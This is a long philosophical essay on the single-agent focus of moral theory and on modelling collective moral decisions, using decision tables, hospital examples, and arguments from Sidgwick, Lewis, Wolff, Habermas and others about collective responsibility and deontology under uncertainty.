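# Moral philosophy's focus on the single agent, and the modelling of collective moral decisions

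## Deciding alone and deciding together

Moral philosophy, or ethics, is the study of how people ought to act and of what makes acts right or wrong. One part of it, normative ethics, develops general theories to answer these questions. The best-known of these theories are about what one person ought to do in her situation, and they treat everyone else's behaviour as part of that situation. But juries, hospital boards and governments make many moral choices as groups, and people who choose separately often bring about a result that none of them controls. This has led to the charge that moral philosophy lacks adequate models of collective moral decisions, which are decisions that several agents make or whose results depend on several agents.

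Judging that charge requires an exact way of describing choices. Most of the terms come from decision theory, the study of how agents do or should choose among options.

### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem specifies an agent, the agent's options, the possible outcomes of each option, and how the agent evaluates those outcomes. *Decision Problems*, a chapter on the foundations of the subject, defines an option as an action that the agent can either perform or forgo. The outcome of an option usually depends on something outside the agent's control, which decision theorists call the state of the world. The option and the state together determine the outcome. The evaluation assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, that expresses how good the outcome is by the agent's standards.

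The philosopher Ben Eggleston has a medical example that shows all the parts at work. In Eggleston (2017), in *Decision Theory*, a public-health doctor faces an outbreak and has two antibiotics. The conventional one will certainly eradicate the disease in part. The experimental one has a 30 per cent chance of eradicating it completely and a 70 per cent chance of changing nothing. With the states as columns, the problem looks like this:

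| Option | Disease responds to the new drug (probability 0.3) | Disease does not respond (probability 0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional antibiotic | Partial eradication: 2 | Partial eradication: 2 | 2.0 |
| Experimental antibiotic | Complete eradication: 5 | No change: 1 | 2.2 |

The last column gives a weighted average, found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results along the row. For the experimental drug that is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2, so a doctor who maximises expected utility will prescribe it. The margin is small, and if the chance of success fell below one in four, the conventional drug would have the higher expected utility. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities matter. Eggleston assumes that moving from partial to complete eradication is three times as great an improvement as moving from no change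 to partial eradication, and utilities of 27, 21 and 19 would represent that just as well as 5, 2 and 1.

A table this small omits side effects, cost, and whether the patients agreed to an untested drug, among other things. It also assumes that the states are independent of the act, both causally and in their probabilities, as required by Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 work made such tables standard. This is reasonable for a disease, because whether it would respond to the new drug does not depend on which drug the doctor prescribes. The assumption is much less secure when the states are another doctor's choices.

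### One hospital, four kinds of decision

Eggleston's doctor decides alone. Nurses may affect the result by giving doses late, and patients by stopping their tablets, but she can enter these possibilities in her table as further states, each with a probability. She is an isolated agent in the sense that she is the only chooser in the model, which treats everyone else's behaviour as given.

Now suppose that the outbreak covers two wards, each with its own doctor, and that patients move between them. If both doctors use the experimental drug, they clear the infection, an outcome worth 5. If both use the conventional drug, they partly clear it, which is worth 2. If they choose differently, each ward reinfects the other and nothing changes, which is worth 1. The first doctor can still draw a table, but its columns are now the second doctor's options. An encyclopedia article, *Decision Theory*,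 describes the ordinary case: "The agent decides the row, the world decides the column". Here the second doctor decides the column, and she faces the same table with the rows and columns swapped.

The arithmetic still works, up to a point. The experimental drug is the better choice for the first doctor if she thinks there is more than a one in five chance that her colleague will also use it. But that chance is hard for her to estimate, because his choice depends on what he expects her to do, which depends in turn on what he thinks she expects of him. A formal description of a situation like this, where each party's result depends on the choices of several agents, is called a game. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) describes game theory as the modelling of parties who have different interests and interact in the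 same domain. The two doctors are in a game even though their interests are the same.

The hospital could take the choice away from both of them and give it to a drugs committee, which hears the evidence, votes, and issues one policy for all wards. The committee is again a single chooser, though its members may disagree about every number in the table. Philosophers call an organised body with its own procedures for forming judgements and acting on them a group agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) distinguishes people who reason as members of a body that can reach its own decisions from independent individuals who work out with each other what they ought to do. Two doctors who compare notes over lunch are still independent individuals, because talking things over is not enough to create a group agent. The problem of the two wards also remains within the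 committee, since each member still has to decide how to vote and the result depends on how the others vote.

Finally, the hospital might leave the choice to its medical director and instruct her to act on the judgements of the people concerned. The pharmacist thinks it wrong to give anyone an unproven drug without consent. The epidemiologist thinks the number of infections prevented should decide the matter, and the patients' representative is torn. The director decides alone, as the first doctor did, but she must now consider other people's moral judgements. She may want an aggregation rule, which turns several people's preferences or judgements into one. A machine can take her place. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) proposes a design in which an artificial agent uses formal argument to combine the norms of several stakeholders (people or organisations whose interests or judgements the decision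 ought to take into account). The stakeholders may hold different ethical theories. The paper leaves to later work the problem of how to make sure that such a machine treats them all fairly.

Existing classifications draw these lines in slightly different places. Eggleston sorts decision theories by whether one person, several interacting people, or a group makes the decision. His example for groups is social choice theory, the mathematical study of aggregation rules. The committee and the director would both fall under this last heading. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018), a survey of technical work, divides its field into four areas, two of which cover individual and collective decision frameworks. The collective area includes systems in which many agents govern one another through shared norms, but also a system that learns a model of many people's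 preferences and then computes the decision itself. The difference matters morally because the committee chooses its policy as a body, disagreeing members included, whereas the director's advisers do not choose hers. If her policy is bad, she cannot excuse herself simply by pointing to their views.

### Who counts and who decides

The numbers in the table can measure anyone's good. The doctor with the two antibiotics might score outcomes by her own career prospects, by her patients' health, or by the welfare of everyone the disease could reach. In each case, the table still has one chooser and two options. Whose interests count is a separate question from who decides, though discussions of "individualism" in ethics often conflate the two.

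Utilitarianism most clearly shows the difference between who decides and whose interests count. It is the theory that one ought to do whatever produces the most well-being overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists among the components of the classical form the claims that the consequences for all people or sentient beings matter, and that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to any other. Yet the same entry defines the right act by comparison with the other acts "available to the agent on that occasion". So an agent who decides alone need not be selfish. Conversely, a hospital board of twenty people may vote by impeccable procedures and care only about the hospital's income.

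People can also be involved in a decision because their interests are affected or because their judgement is consulted. The director must weigh the interests of an unconscious patient who cannot offer a judgement, while the epidemiologist offers a judgement but may have no interests of his own at stake. If her advisers disagree about whether benefits and harms are what matter, the director cannot resolve their disagreement with a rule for adding up benefits and harms across patients.

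The trust game gives some reason to doubt that it is enough for each agent to count everyone's interests and decide accordingly. In the version Conitzer and colleagues describe, one player receives $100 and may hand back any part of it to the experimenter, who triples that part and gives it to a second player. The second player may then return as much or as little as he likes. If both cared only about their own money, the second would return nothing, and the first, foreseeing this, would hand over nothing. In experiments, people generally do give money in both roles. Concern for others could explain some of this, and game theory can accommodate such concern by including other people's welfare in an agent's utility. But Conitzer and colleagues argue that this is not the whole explanation. Many people think it wrong for the second player to keep everything because the first player chose to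 trust him, and utilities assigned before the game begins cannot reflect that choice. If they are right, the presence of a second decision-maker matters morally even after everyone's interests have been counted.

### Two families of theory

Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right when no alternative open to the agent has better consequences. Utilitarianism is the version that measures consequences by well-being. Consequentialists disagree about whether actual or expected consequences matter. Suppose the doctor prescribes the experimental drug and the disease does not respond. The conventional drug would have done more good, so she acted wrongly if actual consequences are what matter. According to Eggleston, the utilitarian J.J.C. Smart agreed that such a choice is wrong but held that it is rational if it maximizes expected utility. Frank Jackson held that rightness itself depends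 on expected value, and Thoma writes in *Decision Theory* that many consequentialists agree with him. They can easily turn their moral theory into a decision table by scoring the outcomes by how good they are and choosing the row with the highest expectation.

Principle-based ethics, also called deontological ethics, judges acts by duties, rights or rules and not only by consequences. If the doctor promised a patient that she would use no untested drugs, a classical utilitarian will ask only what harm breaking the promise would do, while a deontologist will count the promise itself as a reason to keep it. Most people reason like deontologists at least some of the time. As Conitzer and colleagues point out, few would think it acceptable to take a healthy patient's organs to save five others. *Duty and Doubt*, an essay by a deontologist, argues that one may not aim to minimise breaches of a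 duty overall, because each agent must attend first to his or her own wrongdoing. On this view, the doctor may not break her promise even to stop two colleagues from breaking theirs. Deontology therefore focuses on the single agent more sharply than consequentialism does, and does so deliberately. The same essay concedes that consequentialism has one apparent advantage, which is that it pairs neatly with standard decision theory.

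### Three claims in one charge

The complaint that moral philosophy has neglected collective decisions contains three claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The historical claim is that moral philosophers have mostly addressed single agents. Readers can test this by looking at what the major theories require and of whom. Eggleston's remark that these theories draw mostly on the part of decision theory that deals with individuals gives the claim at least some support. The claim is about who decides, so showing that a theory gives weight to everyone's interests does not refute it.

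Another claim, about form, is that ethical theories seldom spell out the options, states, outcomes and evaluation in the decision problems they apply to. Conitzer and colleagues make a similar complaint when they write that moral theories must offer AI developers "more than vague, general criteria". This claim is independent of the historical one. Expected-value consequentialism is formal enough to fill in the antibiotic table, yet it applies there to one doctor, while a hospital code that tells staff to "work together for the good of the patient" covers many people without specifying any part of the decision problem.

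The last, practical claim is that designers of machines that serve several stakeholders lack guidance they need. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) links this to the lack of formal statements: "Prescriptions of good behaviour suffice for people, for machines we need algorithms." A good doctor can apply a hospital's code because she fills its gaps with judgement and training, whereas a program needs someone to have filled them beforehand. The problem was still open when *Ethical Decision Making in Multi Agent Systems* (2025) asked how to turn the principles of normative ethics into working support for decisions in multi-agent systems.

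Even so, the practical claim does not follow from the other two, because guidance need not come from moral philosophers. Economists, political theorists and mathematicians have studied voting rules at length, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from that work by letting models of several people's moral values vote on the alternatives. Greene, Rossi and colleagues look to the same literature in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (2016). A designer may learn from it of a fault to check for, however, and still have to choose a rule. For example, *Accounting for Context* (2026) reports that a broad class of methods for aggregating moral preferences violates the weak Pareto principle, which roughly requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking should too.

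## Why moral philosophy addressed the individual

Some philosophers who survey their own subject admit that it concentrates on one person at a time. Henry Richardson's article on moral reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes up seven questions, such as how people notice moral considerations and how they deal with conflicts between them. He waits until the last question, how people reason with one another, to remark that he has mostly been treating moral reasoning "as if it were a solitary endeavor". He calls this a convenient simplification at best, and he makes it even though his own definition allows the reasoner to be an individual or a collective.

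Richardson's examples fit the admission. In one, from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student in occupied Paris has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. In another, from W. D. Ross, a man must break an appointment to prevent a serious accident. Even the definition of a moral dilemma that Richardson adopts from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong involves a single agent, who ought to do each of two things but cannot do both, where neither duty overrides the other. Suppose that one doctor ought to secure the last ventilator for her patient and another doctor ought to secure it for his. The hospital clearly has a problem, but neither doctor is in a dilemma by this definition.

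The philosophy dissertation *Making Moral Decisions* (2001) criticises the field more broadly. It calls models of moral decision from the utilitarian, Kantian and virtue traditions "monological", meaning that one reasoner can work through them without talking to anybody. Remarks like these are testimony from people who know the literature, not a count of what philosophers have published, and the dissertation was promoting a rival model. The historical claim also depends on what one includes in moral philosophy. Political philosophers have written about constitutions, consent and voting for centuries, and the charge of neglect looks much weaker if their work is included.

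### The division between ethics and politics

In the second chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle assigns the study of the human good to politics, which he ranks above the other practical arts because it directs them. He adds that even if the good is the same for a person and a city, the city's good is greater and more complete. His ethics is the first part of an inquiry that continues with laws and constitutions.

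In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defined a method of ethics as a rational procedure for determining what individual human beings ought to do. He left the constitution and public conduct of governed societies to politics, though he called this division provisional. He considered the objection that governments act only through individuals, alone or in combination, so principles for the acts of individuals ought to cover everything that governments do. Sidgwick replied that by the same reasoning ethics would include every useful art. A sea-captain has a moral duty to navigate his ship properly, and adults have a duty to look after their health, but navigation and medicine are still separate subjects from ethics.

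The comparison with navigation supports less than Sidgwick needed. A captain can use the rules of navigation to reach a port, but they do not settle whether he ought to go there. Politics, as Sidgwick defines it, is the study of what governments ought to do and how much control the governed ought to have over them, and he accepts that ethics and politics both aim to determine what ought to be. His argument is therefore a case for dividing the labour, and gives no reason to think that the decisions of groups lie outside morality. The distinction is especially slight for a utilitarian because, as Sidgwick observes later in the book, a legislator choosing rules and a private person choosing an act rely on the same kind of forecast of effects on the general happiness.

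Ethics kept one part of political life, the individual's duty under the government he happens to have. Sidgwick thought that existing law fixes many details of that duty. Justice requires a man to give others what is theirs, but the law decides what is theirs, so if the law changed, his duty would change too. Sidgwick gives the example of a slave-owner who becomes convinced that the law should abolish slavery. This man, he says, need not conclude that he must free his own slaves at once. He may think immediate abolition hopeless, or even bad for the slaves, and so work for laws that would remove the worst evils while treating his own slaves humanely. Few readers today would accept this, but it shows the effect of separating ethics from politics. The slave-owner treats a whole institution, kept going by thousands of people, as a circumstance of his own decision, and the question of how those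 people might end it together is left to politics.

Philosophers could have treated moral and political theory together. In a book on David Hume, the political theorist Russell Hardin credits Hume with recognising them as "a single enterprise" a century before Sidgwick wrote.

In the twentieth century, economists and mathematicians did much of the formal work on decisions that involve several parties. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern established game theory in a 1944 book. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 book established social choice theory with a theorem about the limits of any rule for combining people's rankings. Welfare economics, which judges economic arrangements by their effects on people's well-being, was older than both, but it also developed within economics.

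Philosophers did borrow from these subjects. John Nash studied the bargaining problem, in which two parties would both gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, his work has been important to theories that justify moral and political orders as contracts. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff points out in *In Defense of Anarchism* that John Rawls used models from bargaining theory in his early essay "Justice as Fairness". The disciplines were separate, but from the 1940s onwards a moral philosopher who wanted a model of several choosers could find one.

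This may explain where people studied collective decisions, but it does not show that moral philosophers were right to leave the subject to others. Some philosophers, however, have argued that ethics should start with the individual.

### Only individuals bear duties

H. D. Lewis wrote *Collective Responsibility* (1948) when the question of German war guilt was still fresh. He begins from the principle that nobody can be responsible, in the ethical sense, for another person's conduct. Being responsible, he says, simply means being a moral agent, someone capable of acting rightly or wrongly in a way that makes the conduct morally good or bad. "Society" and "the social structure" are abstractions, so they cannot be agents of this kind. When a group does wrong, any guilt must therefore belong to particular people, each for what he himself did. An ethics addressed only to individuals also needs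 the premise, which Lewis does not spell out, that a theory has nothing left to settle once it has settled what each person, taken one at a time, ought to do.

Lewis tests his view on a burglary. A hardened thief carries it out with a reluctant novice. An acquaintance with a grudge against the victim has told them when to strike, someone else covers their escape, and a receiver disposes of the goods. Lewis thinks it is loose talk to say that all five share the responsibility, because the guilt of each is proportionate to his own part. In his words, "It is not one crime that we have but many." He treats social injustice in the same way. Heinrich Gomperz had argued that when a poor woman steals a loaf for her starving children, society is as responsible as she is. Lewis answers that she alone is to blame for the theft, if anyone is. He holds that other people are to blame for a different wrong,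 leaving her in desperate need, and each of them only in proportion to what he might have done about it.

Lewis also explains practices that seem to presuppose shared guilt, as when a teacher who cannot find the culprits punishes the whole class, or a prime minister takes the blame for his chief of staff. He says these are useful expedients in which people bear the consequences of what others did without sharing their guilt. He fears that if guilt were literally shared, all members of a group would be equally good or equally bad. That fear is justified only against a crude form of the opposing view, since one can blame a company for poisoning a river without thinking that its night cleaner is as guilty as its chief executive.

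The claims that groups cannot form intentions and cannot be blameworthy as groups go back to Lewis and the sociologist Max Weber, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*. Narveson (2002), in *Collective responsibility*, similarly holds that any moral statement about a collective must translate into requirements on individuals, and that if a crime were irreducibly collective, nobody could justly distribute the blame for it among the members. Giubilini and Levy (2018), in *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, largely agree, arguing that most talk of collective responsibility reduces to some form of individual responsibility, but they identify one kind that does not. Theorists of group agency go further and reject Lewis's premise that no group is a moral agent. Part of that dispute, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is over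 whether a group must meet the same strict conditions for responsibility as a person.

Christopher Kutz and Samuel Scheffler raise a different difficulty, which remains even if only individuals can be guilty. Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that hardly any single airman made a difference to whether the city burned. If a person's guilt depended on the difference he made, each airman would bear almost no guilt, and almost nobody would be answerable for an enormous harm. Kutz argues instead that a person can be accountable for what a group does if he intentionally takes part in it. He keeps the individual as the bearer of responsibility but rejects the unspoken premise that one can assess each person's conduct separately, without first describing what they were doing together.

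Scheffler's essay "Individual Responsibility in a Global Age" (1995) examines the ordinary idea of responsibility, in which people hold themselves more responsible for what they do than for what they fail to prevent, and more responsible for near effects than for remote ones. Scheffler argues that this way of thinking becomes harder to maintain when markets and large institutions link the small acts of millions of people to harms far away. He doubts whether the familiar principles, applied to one person at a time, still capture what matters about such acts, but he does not claim to have a replacement.

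Lewis could make some reply to both. He measured guilt by a person's "part in the joint undertaking", and someone can have a part without making a difference to the outcome. The man who covers the burglars' escape, for example, does nothing to bring about the theft. Against Scheffler, Lewis could say that people's duties have grown with their knowledge and their reach but remain the duties of individuals. But he also concedes that a person can normally change social conditions only through concerted action, which requires leadership and wide agreement. He says this so that readers will not take poverty and war as a direct measure of human wickedness. It also means that what each neighbour might have done for the poor woman depends on what the other neighbours were ready to do, so nobody can work out their shares of blame by examining them one at a time.

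### Nobody may hand over moral judgement

A defender of the individual could grant that groups are agents and still deny that anyone should let a group settle a moral question for her. Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, a chapter from the same book on anarchism, builds such an argument from Kant's idea of autonomy, which is submission to laws that one has made for oneself. Its steps are these:

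1. People who have free will and can reason are responsible for what they do.
2. Because they can reason about their choices, they have a continuing obligation to take responsibility for them, which includes trying to find out what they ought to do.
3. Taking responsibility means making the final decision oneself. An autonomous person may do what someone tells him, but not because that person has told him.
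4. Anyone who accepts a group's verdict as binding acts as he does because the group has decided it.

So a person who lets a group decide for him neglects an obligation. Wolff thinks he also remains responsible for what he then does, because people can give up their autonomy but not their responsibility.

Wolff says that a responsible person can still learn about his duties from others, but as one mathematician learns from another, by following an argument and seeing that it is valid, rather than as people learn from an explorer, by believing reports about places they cannot see. He can also follow orders. On a sinking ship where everyone else is obeying the captain, a passenger may decide to do what the captain says because confusion would lead to deaths. Wolff denies that the passenger is obeying anyone, since he would do the same if the others were following a fellow passenger's orders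 instead.

Wolff is writing about the state, but his argument applies to any body that votes. He allows one form of collective decision that leaves everyone autonomous, a direct democracy that adopts only what all its members vote for. Under majority rule, Wolff argues, the outvoted minority must submit to a decision they rejected. Promising beforehand to accept the result doesn't change this, because people could equally promise to obey a monarch, or a dictator chosen daily by lot. Such a promise binds them, but they give up their autonomy by making it. Electing representatives adds to the problem. Wolff imagines an election about four issues, with three, four, two and three serious options. There are 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 possible combinations of views but only a handful of candidates, so most voters will have compromised their judgement before they vote.

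Suppose a pharmacist on a hospital's drugs committee votes against an experimental antibiotic and loses. Wolff would let her dispense it if she concludes that having two rival policies in the hospital would do patients more harm, but he would not let her treat the vote itself as settling what she ought to do. His view seems right if the committee has voted for something monstrous. It is less convincing for ordinary decisions, in which the members agreed on a procedure because they expected to disagree.

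Wolff comes close to allowing for such procedures. He describes a community that agrees unanimously on principles for arbitrating economic disputes. In his view, a member who later loses a case must accept the arbitration board's ruling, whatever it is, but keeps his autonomy because the principles came from his own will. It is not obvious why unanimous agreement on a voting rule should be so different. Wolff's best answer is probably that the principles guide the board towards certain results, whereas a voting rule alone allows any result. If so, a committee whose charter limits what it may decide is easier to reconcile with its members' autonomy than his attack on majority rule suggests.

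Wolff also concedes that a patient can reasonably give up autonomy by committing himself to whatever treatment his doctor prescribes. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz has a general account of such cases, which Richardson describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It relies on what Raz calls exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. For example, Ann has to make an investment decision after a long and stressful day. She has reason not to act on her own view of the investment's merits, because she is tired and likely to get it wrong. Richardson adds that exclusionary reasons can also be social, since people may get worse results overall if each acts on his own unrestricted judgement. A doctor whose ward exchanges patients with another ward might therefore have good reason to follow the committee's policy even when she would have chosen the other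 drug.

This kind of account rejects Wolff's third step, that taking responsibility means making every final decision on one's own view of the merits. On this account, Ann takes responsibility by recognising when not to trust herself. Wolff could answer that she still decided for herself to set her opinion aside, and that nobody has acquired a right to command her. That answer saves his thesis about the authority of states, but it leaves him with a rather weak argument against collective moral decisions, because people may now follow a group's verdict whenever they have good reason to think that doing so will work out better.

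The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected instead to the assumption that one person could complete the moral judgement alone. In Kant's test, a person considers whether she could will that everyone adopt the principle she acts on, and she can do this by herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, his alternative requires her to submit the principle to other people. He considers a norm valid if and only if all concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable effects of its general observance on each person's interests and values. They find this out through a discussion in which anyone able to speak and act may take part, question any assertion, introduce new ones and express needs and desires, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Habermas therefore denies that the pharmacist could have established the right norm by thinking alone in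 her office, but he does not ask her to bow to a majority, since the standard is the agreement of all.

Christopher McMahon has replied that "dialogue" can mean two things here. People may judge separately and find that they agree, in which case individuals still do the judging. Or everyone affected may make a single joint judgement. McMahon attributes this stronger view to Habermas and thinks it incoherent. If each participant has to wait for the others before judging, none of them has a reason to judge the norm valid from his own perspective. And once one person departed from a norm, the agreement that made it valid would be gone, so nobody could tell him he was wrong.

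Another criticism is that some of the people a norm affects, such as the unborn, cannot take part in the discussion. The participants must then imagine what those people would say, just as the solitary reasoner does. Habermas also tried to derive his test of validity from the rules of discussion, but hardly any of his followers or critics believe he succeeded. A more modest point in his favour survives these objections, which is that people are often wrong about what matters to others, and the usual remedy is to ask them. Wolff has no reason to reject this point. Richardson likewise recommends that people who need to cooperate reason together as independent agents.

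### "What shall I do?"

The least contentious argument for starting with the individual rests on the nature of deliberation. People reason morally to decide what to do, and when they succeed, they form an intention. A person can form only her own intentions. She may persuade or order a colleague to act, but persuading or ordering him is then what she has decided to do. Committee members each cast their own vote, and an official signs a document or refuses to. Every collective decision therefore involves people who each face the question "What shall I do?", and a theory that answered it for all of them would seem to leave nobody without guidance.

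One possible reply is that people can also deliberate in the first person plural. Richardson's definition allows for this, and theories of team reasoning are about people who begin by asking what "we" should do. A defender of the focus on the individual can answer that each member of the team must still decide to play her part.

In *Moral Understandings* (1998), Margaret Urban Walker rejects the premise that an individual can frame a moral question by herself and then bring a theory to it. She describes a model, common in modern ethics, in which morality is a compact set of principles that the individual applies to cases much as a judge applies the law. Walker instead treats morality as practices in which people assign responsibilities to one another and call one another to account. When a nurse asks what she should do about a late dose, other people have already settled what falls within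 her job, whose complaints she must answer, and which excuses will count.

Other feminist philosophers, including Seyla Benhabib, made the related criticism that Kantian theories present the moral self as formal and abstract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them first welcomed Habermas's emphasis on including other voices but later criticised him on the same grounds. A defender of the individual can accept that everyone deliberates from a particular standpoint. But the existing assignment of responsibilities may be unfair, for example if nurses regularly take the blame for doctors' mistakes. Someone must be able to see this and object while everyone around her still accepts the arrangement, and she uses her own judgement in doing so.

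Hardin's criticism is about the information that the question requires. In *Morality within the Limits of Reason*, Hardin (1988) stresses that people understand little about causes and effects, and that they are much more limited when the outcome also depends on others. One chapter, "The Strategic Structure of Moral Problems", distinguishes problems by the kind of interaction they involve, such as pure conflict, in which one party can gain only what another loses. Hardin argues that theorists can and should separate many of these structural matters from the harder dispute about what utility is.

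The two doctors whose wards exchange patients already want the same result, so further moral reflection on its value will not tell either of them which drug to prescribe. Hardin can agree that each of them faces the question "What shall I do?", but he disputes the further inference that a description with only one chooser is enough to answer it.

A defender may reply that the first doctor can still put a probability on her colleague's choice. This is sensible if he has prescribed the conventional drug in nine of the last ten outbreaks, whatever the other ward did. But the records are much less useful once he starts to predict her choice too, and she then has to consider his decision problem along with her own.

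## Why ethical theories seldom state decision problems formally

Moral philosophers rarely state decision problems formally. They usually describe a case in prose and argue about what the person in it should do, without listing her options or saying how likely each outcome is. A formal statement would help a doctor, for example, who has to think about a colleague's decision problem as well as her own. Many consequentialists hold that a theory can explain what makes acts right without being a method for choosing them, and many of their opponents doubt that anyone could reduce moral judgement to a formula. Those who did try to express duties in numbers soon met difficulties.

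### Criteria and procedures

In a 1971 article, Eugene Bales distinguished a criterion of rightness, which states what makes acts right whether or not anyone could use it to decide, from a decision procedure, which is a method an agent can follow to reach a decision. He argued that a familiar objection to act utilitarianism, that nobody could use it, confuses the two. A doctor, for example, does not have time to trace the effects of every prescription on everyone alive. Bales argued that act utilitarianism is a criterion, and that it could be true even if people who tried to apply it case by case would do badly.

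Peter Railton developed the idea in a 1984 essay, "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality". In his example, Juan and Linda are married but live apart. One week she sounds low, and he spends a lot of money on an extra trip to see her, though the same money would pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. The trip may be wrong by the consequentialist criterion. But a man who could always stay at home when the money would do more good elsewhere might be incapable of the attachments that make lives go well, so Juan may still have the best character open to him. Railton's consequentialist is committed to living in the way that does the most good, and calculates only when that helps.

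Earlier utilitarians had made similar concessions. According to Richardson's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill accepted that people generally cannot do the calculations, and thought that history had taught them secondary principles that serve well enough. R. M. Hare described utilitarianism as the reasoning of ideally informed "archangels", whom he contrasted with ordinary "proletarians". Richardson also describes the condition that a moral theory should be of practical use to people who are deliberating, which would count against both Mill and Hare.

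Frank Jackson used a medical example to argue that rightness depends on expected value. Jill can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with any of three drugs. The first will relieve it without curing it. One of the other two will cure him and the other will kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. The first drug is the only one a sensible doctor would prescribe, but if actual consequences determine what is right, prescribing it is certainly wrong and Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure. If relief is worth 8, a cure 10 and death −1,000, the first drug has an expected value of 8 and each of the others has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495.

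Even a criterion based on actual consequences needs part of a decision table. To claim that no alternative had better consequences, one must know what the alternatives were and how to compare their results. Only the probabilities are unnecessary, because only the actual state counts. When two people are choosing, judging each act against the actual state can hide the interaction between them. In the two-ward outbreak, suppose both doctors prescribed the conventional drug. Each acted rightly given what the other did, since matching the other ward is worth 2 and differing from it is worth 1. Yet together they could have achieved an outcome worth 5. Donald Regan later wrote a book about this kind of failure.

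### Judgement without a code

John McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979) contains a more radical reason for doing without formal statements. McDowell argues that however carefully a virtuous person tried to write down everything virtue requires as a set of rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically would strike her as wrong. He does not think this would show her to be inconsistent, because he rejects the common assumption that consistent action must come from a formula. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he argues that even continuing a simple series of numbers depends on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way.

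Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, argues that the same fact can count for an act in one case and not in another. Having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason for me to return it. But if I find out that you stole it from the library, I may have no reason to give it back to you. Dancy infers that one cannot assign each fact a fixed weight and add up the weights.

This is a good argument against adding, but a mathematical function can also assign a value to a whole combination of facts. The practical difficulty is the number of combinations. Ten features, each either present or absent, can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and if any feature can reverse the effect of any other, someone has to judge every combination separately. Particularists would add that nobody can list all the features in advance.

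Richardson has other reasons to doubt that anyone will be able to deduce what to do from a finished theory. People test moral theories against their convictions and may revise a theory if they find its implications unacceptable. A theory that reflects the complexity of moral life will also contain conflicting considerations, and priority rules are unlikely to cover every conflict.

None of this prevents anyone from stating a single decision problem formally. A particularist could help the doctor fill in her table for tonight's patient, including the value of each outcome. He just wouldn't guarantee that the same entries will be right tomorrow. Uncodifiability therefore explains why some philosophers offer no general rule for evaluating outcomes, but not why they often leave out the options and probabilities too.

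### Two skiers and a threshold

Some deontologists are absolutists, who hold that certain kinds of act are wrong whatever the consequences. An absolute prohibition is easy to state when the facts are certain. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) asked what an absolutist should do when the facts are uncertain. Tarsney describes their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are descending a mountain by different paths, and each will start an avalanche that kills ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. His moral theory requires him to kill a guilty attacker in defence of others and absolutely forbids him to kill an innocent person. He does not know whether either skier is aware that he will start an avalanche.

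One natural solution is to set a threshold. Suppose the marksman may shoot only if he is at least 95 per cent sure that his target is guilty. He is 96 per cent sure about each of the two skiers, and the probabilities are independent, so he may shoot either one, considered alone. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16 per cent. He apparently may not shoot both, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person would be 7.84 per cent, and he was prepared to accept no more than 5.

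Without a threshold, the absolutist is hardly better off, as Huemer (2010) shows in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* by considering two alternatives. If any chance of breaking the prohibition makes an act wrong, almost everything is wrong, because almost any act has some chance of, say, breaking a forgotten promise. If the prohibition applies only to violations that are certain, it almost never applies. Huemer's example is the rule that one must never knowingly punish the innocent. A court that demands certainty can convict nobody. If it convicts at a 96 per cent probability of guilt and tries a hundred unrelated defendants who just meet that standard, the chance that all of them are guilty is 0.96¹⁰⁰, about 1.7 per cent. The court can then be almost sure that it has punished someone innocent, though each verdict met the standard.

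Giving a forbidden outcome a value of minus infinity, the obvious way to represent an absolute prohibition in a decision table, does not help either. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure him, but their risks of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. She should plainly choose the last. But if a fatal reaction has a value of minus infinity, all three medicines have the same expected utility, because minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity. The calculation therefore permits any of them.

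### Replies for the deontologist

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold by asking whom the prohibition protects. If the prohibition rests on what an individual is entitled to object to, each skier can object only to the 4 per cent risk that he himself is innocent. Nobody bears the combined risk of 7.84 per cent, so nobody can object to it, and the marksman may shoot both. This reply suits a prohibition on killing, which has definite victims, better than it suits a duty owed to no one in particular.

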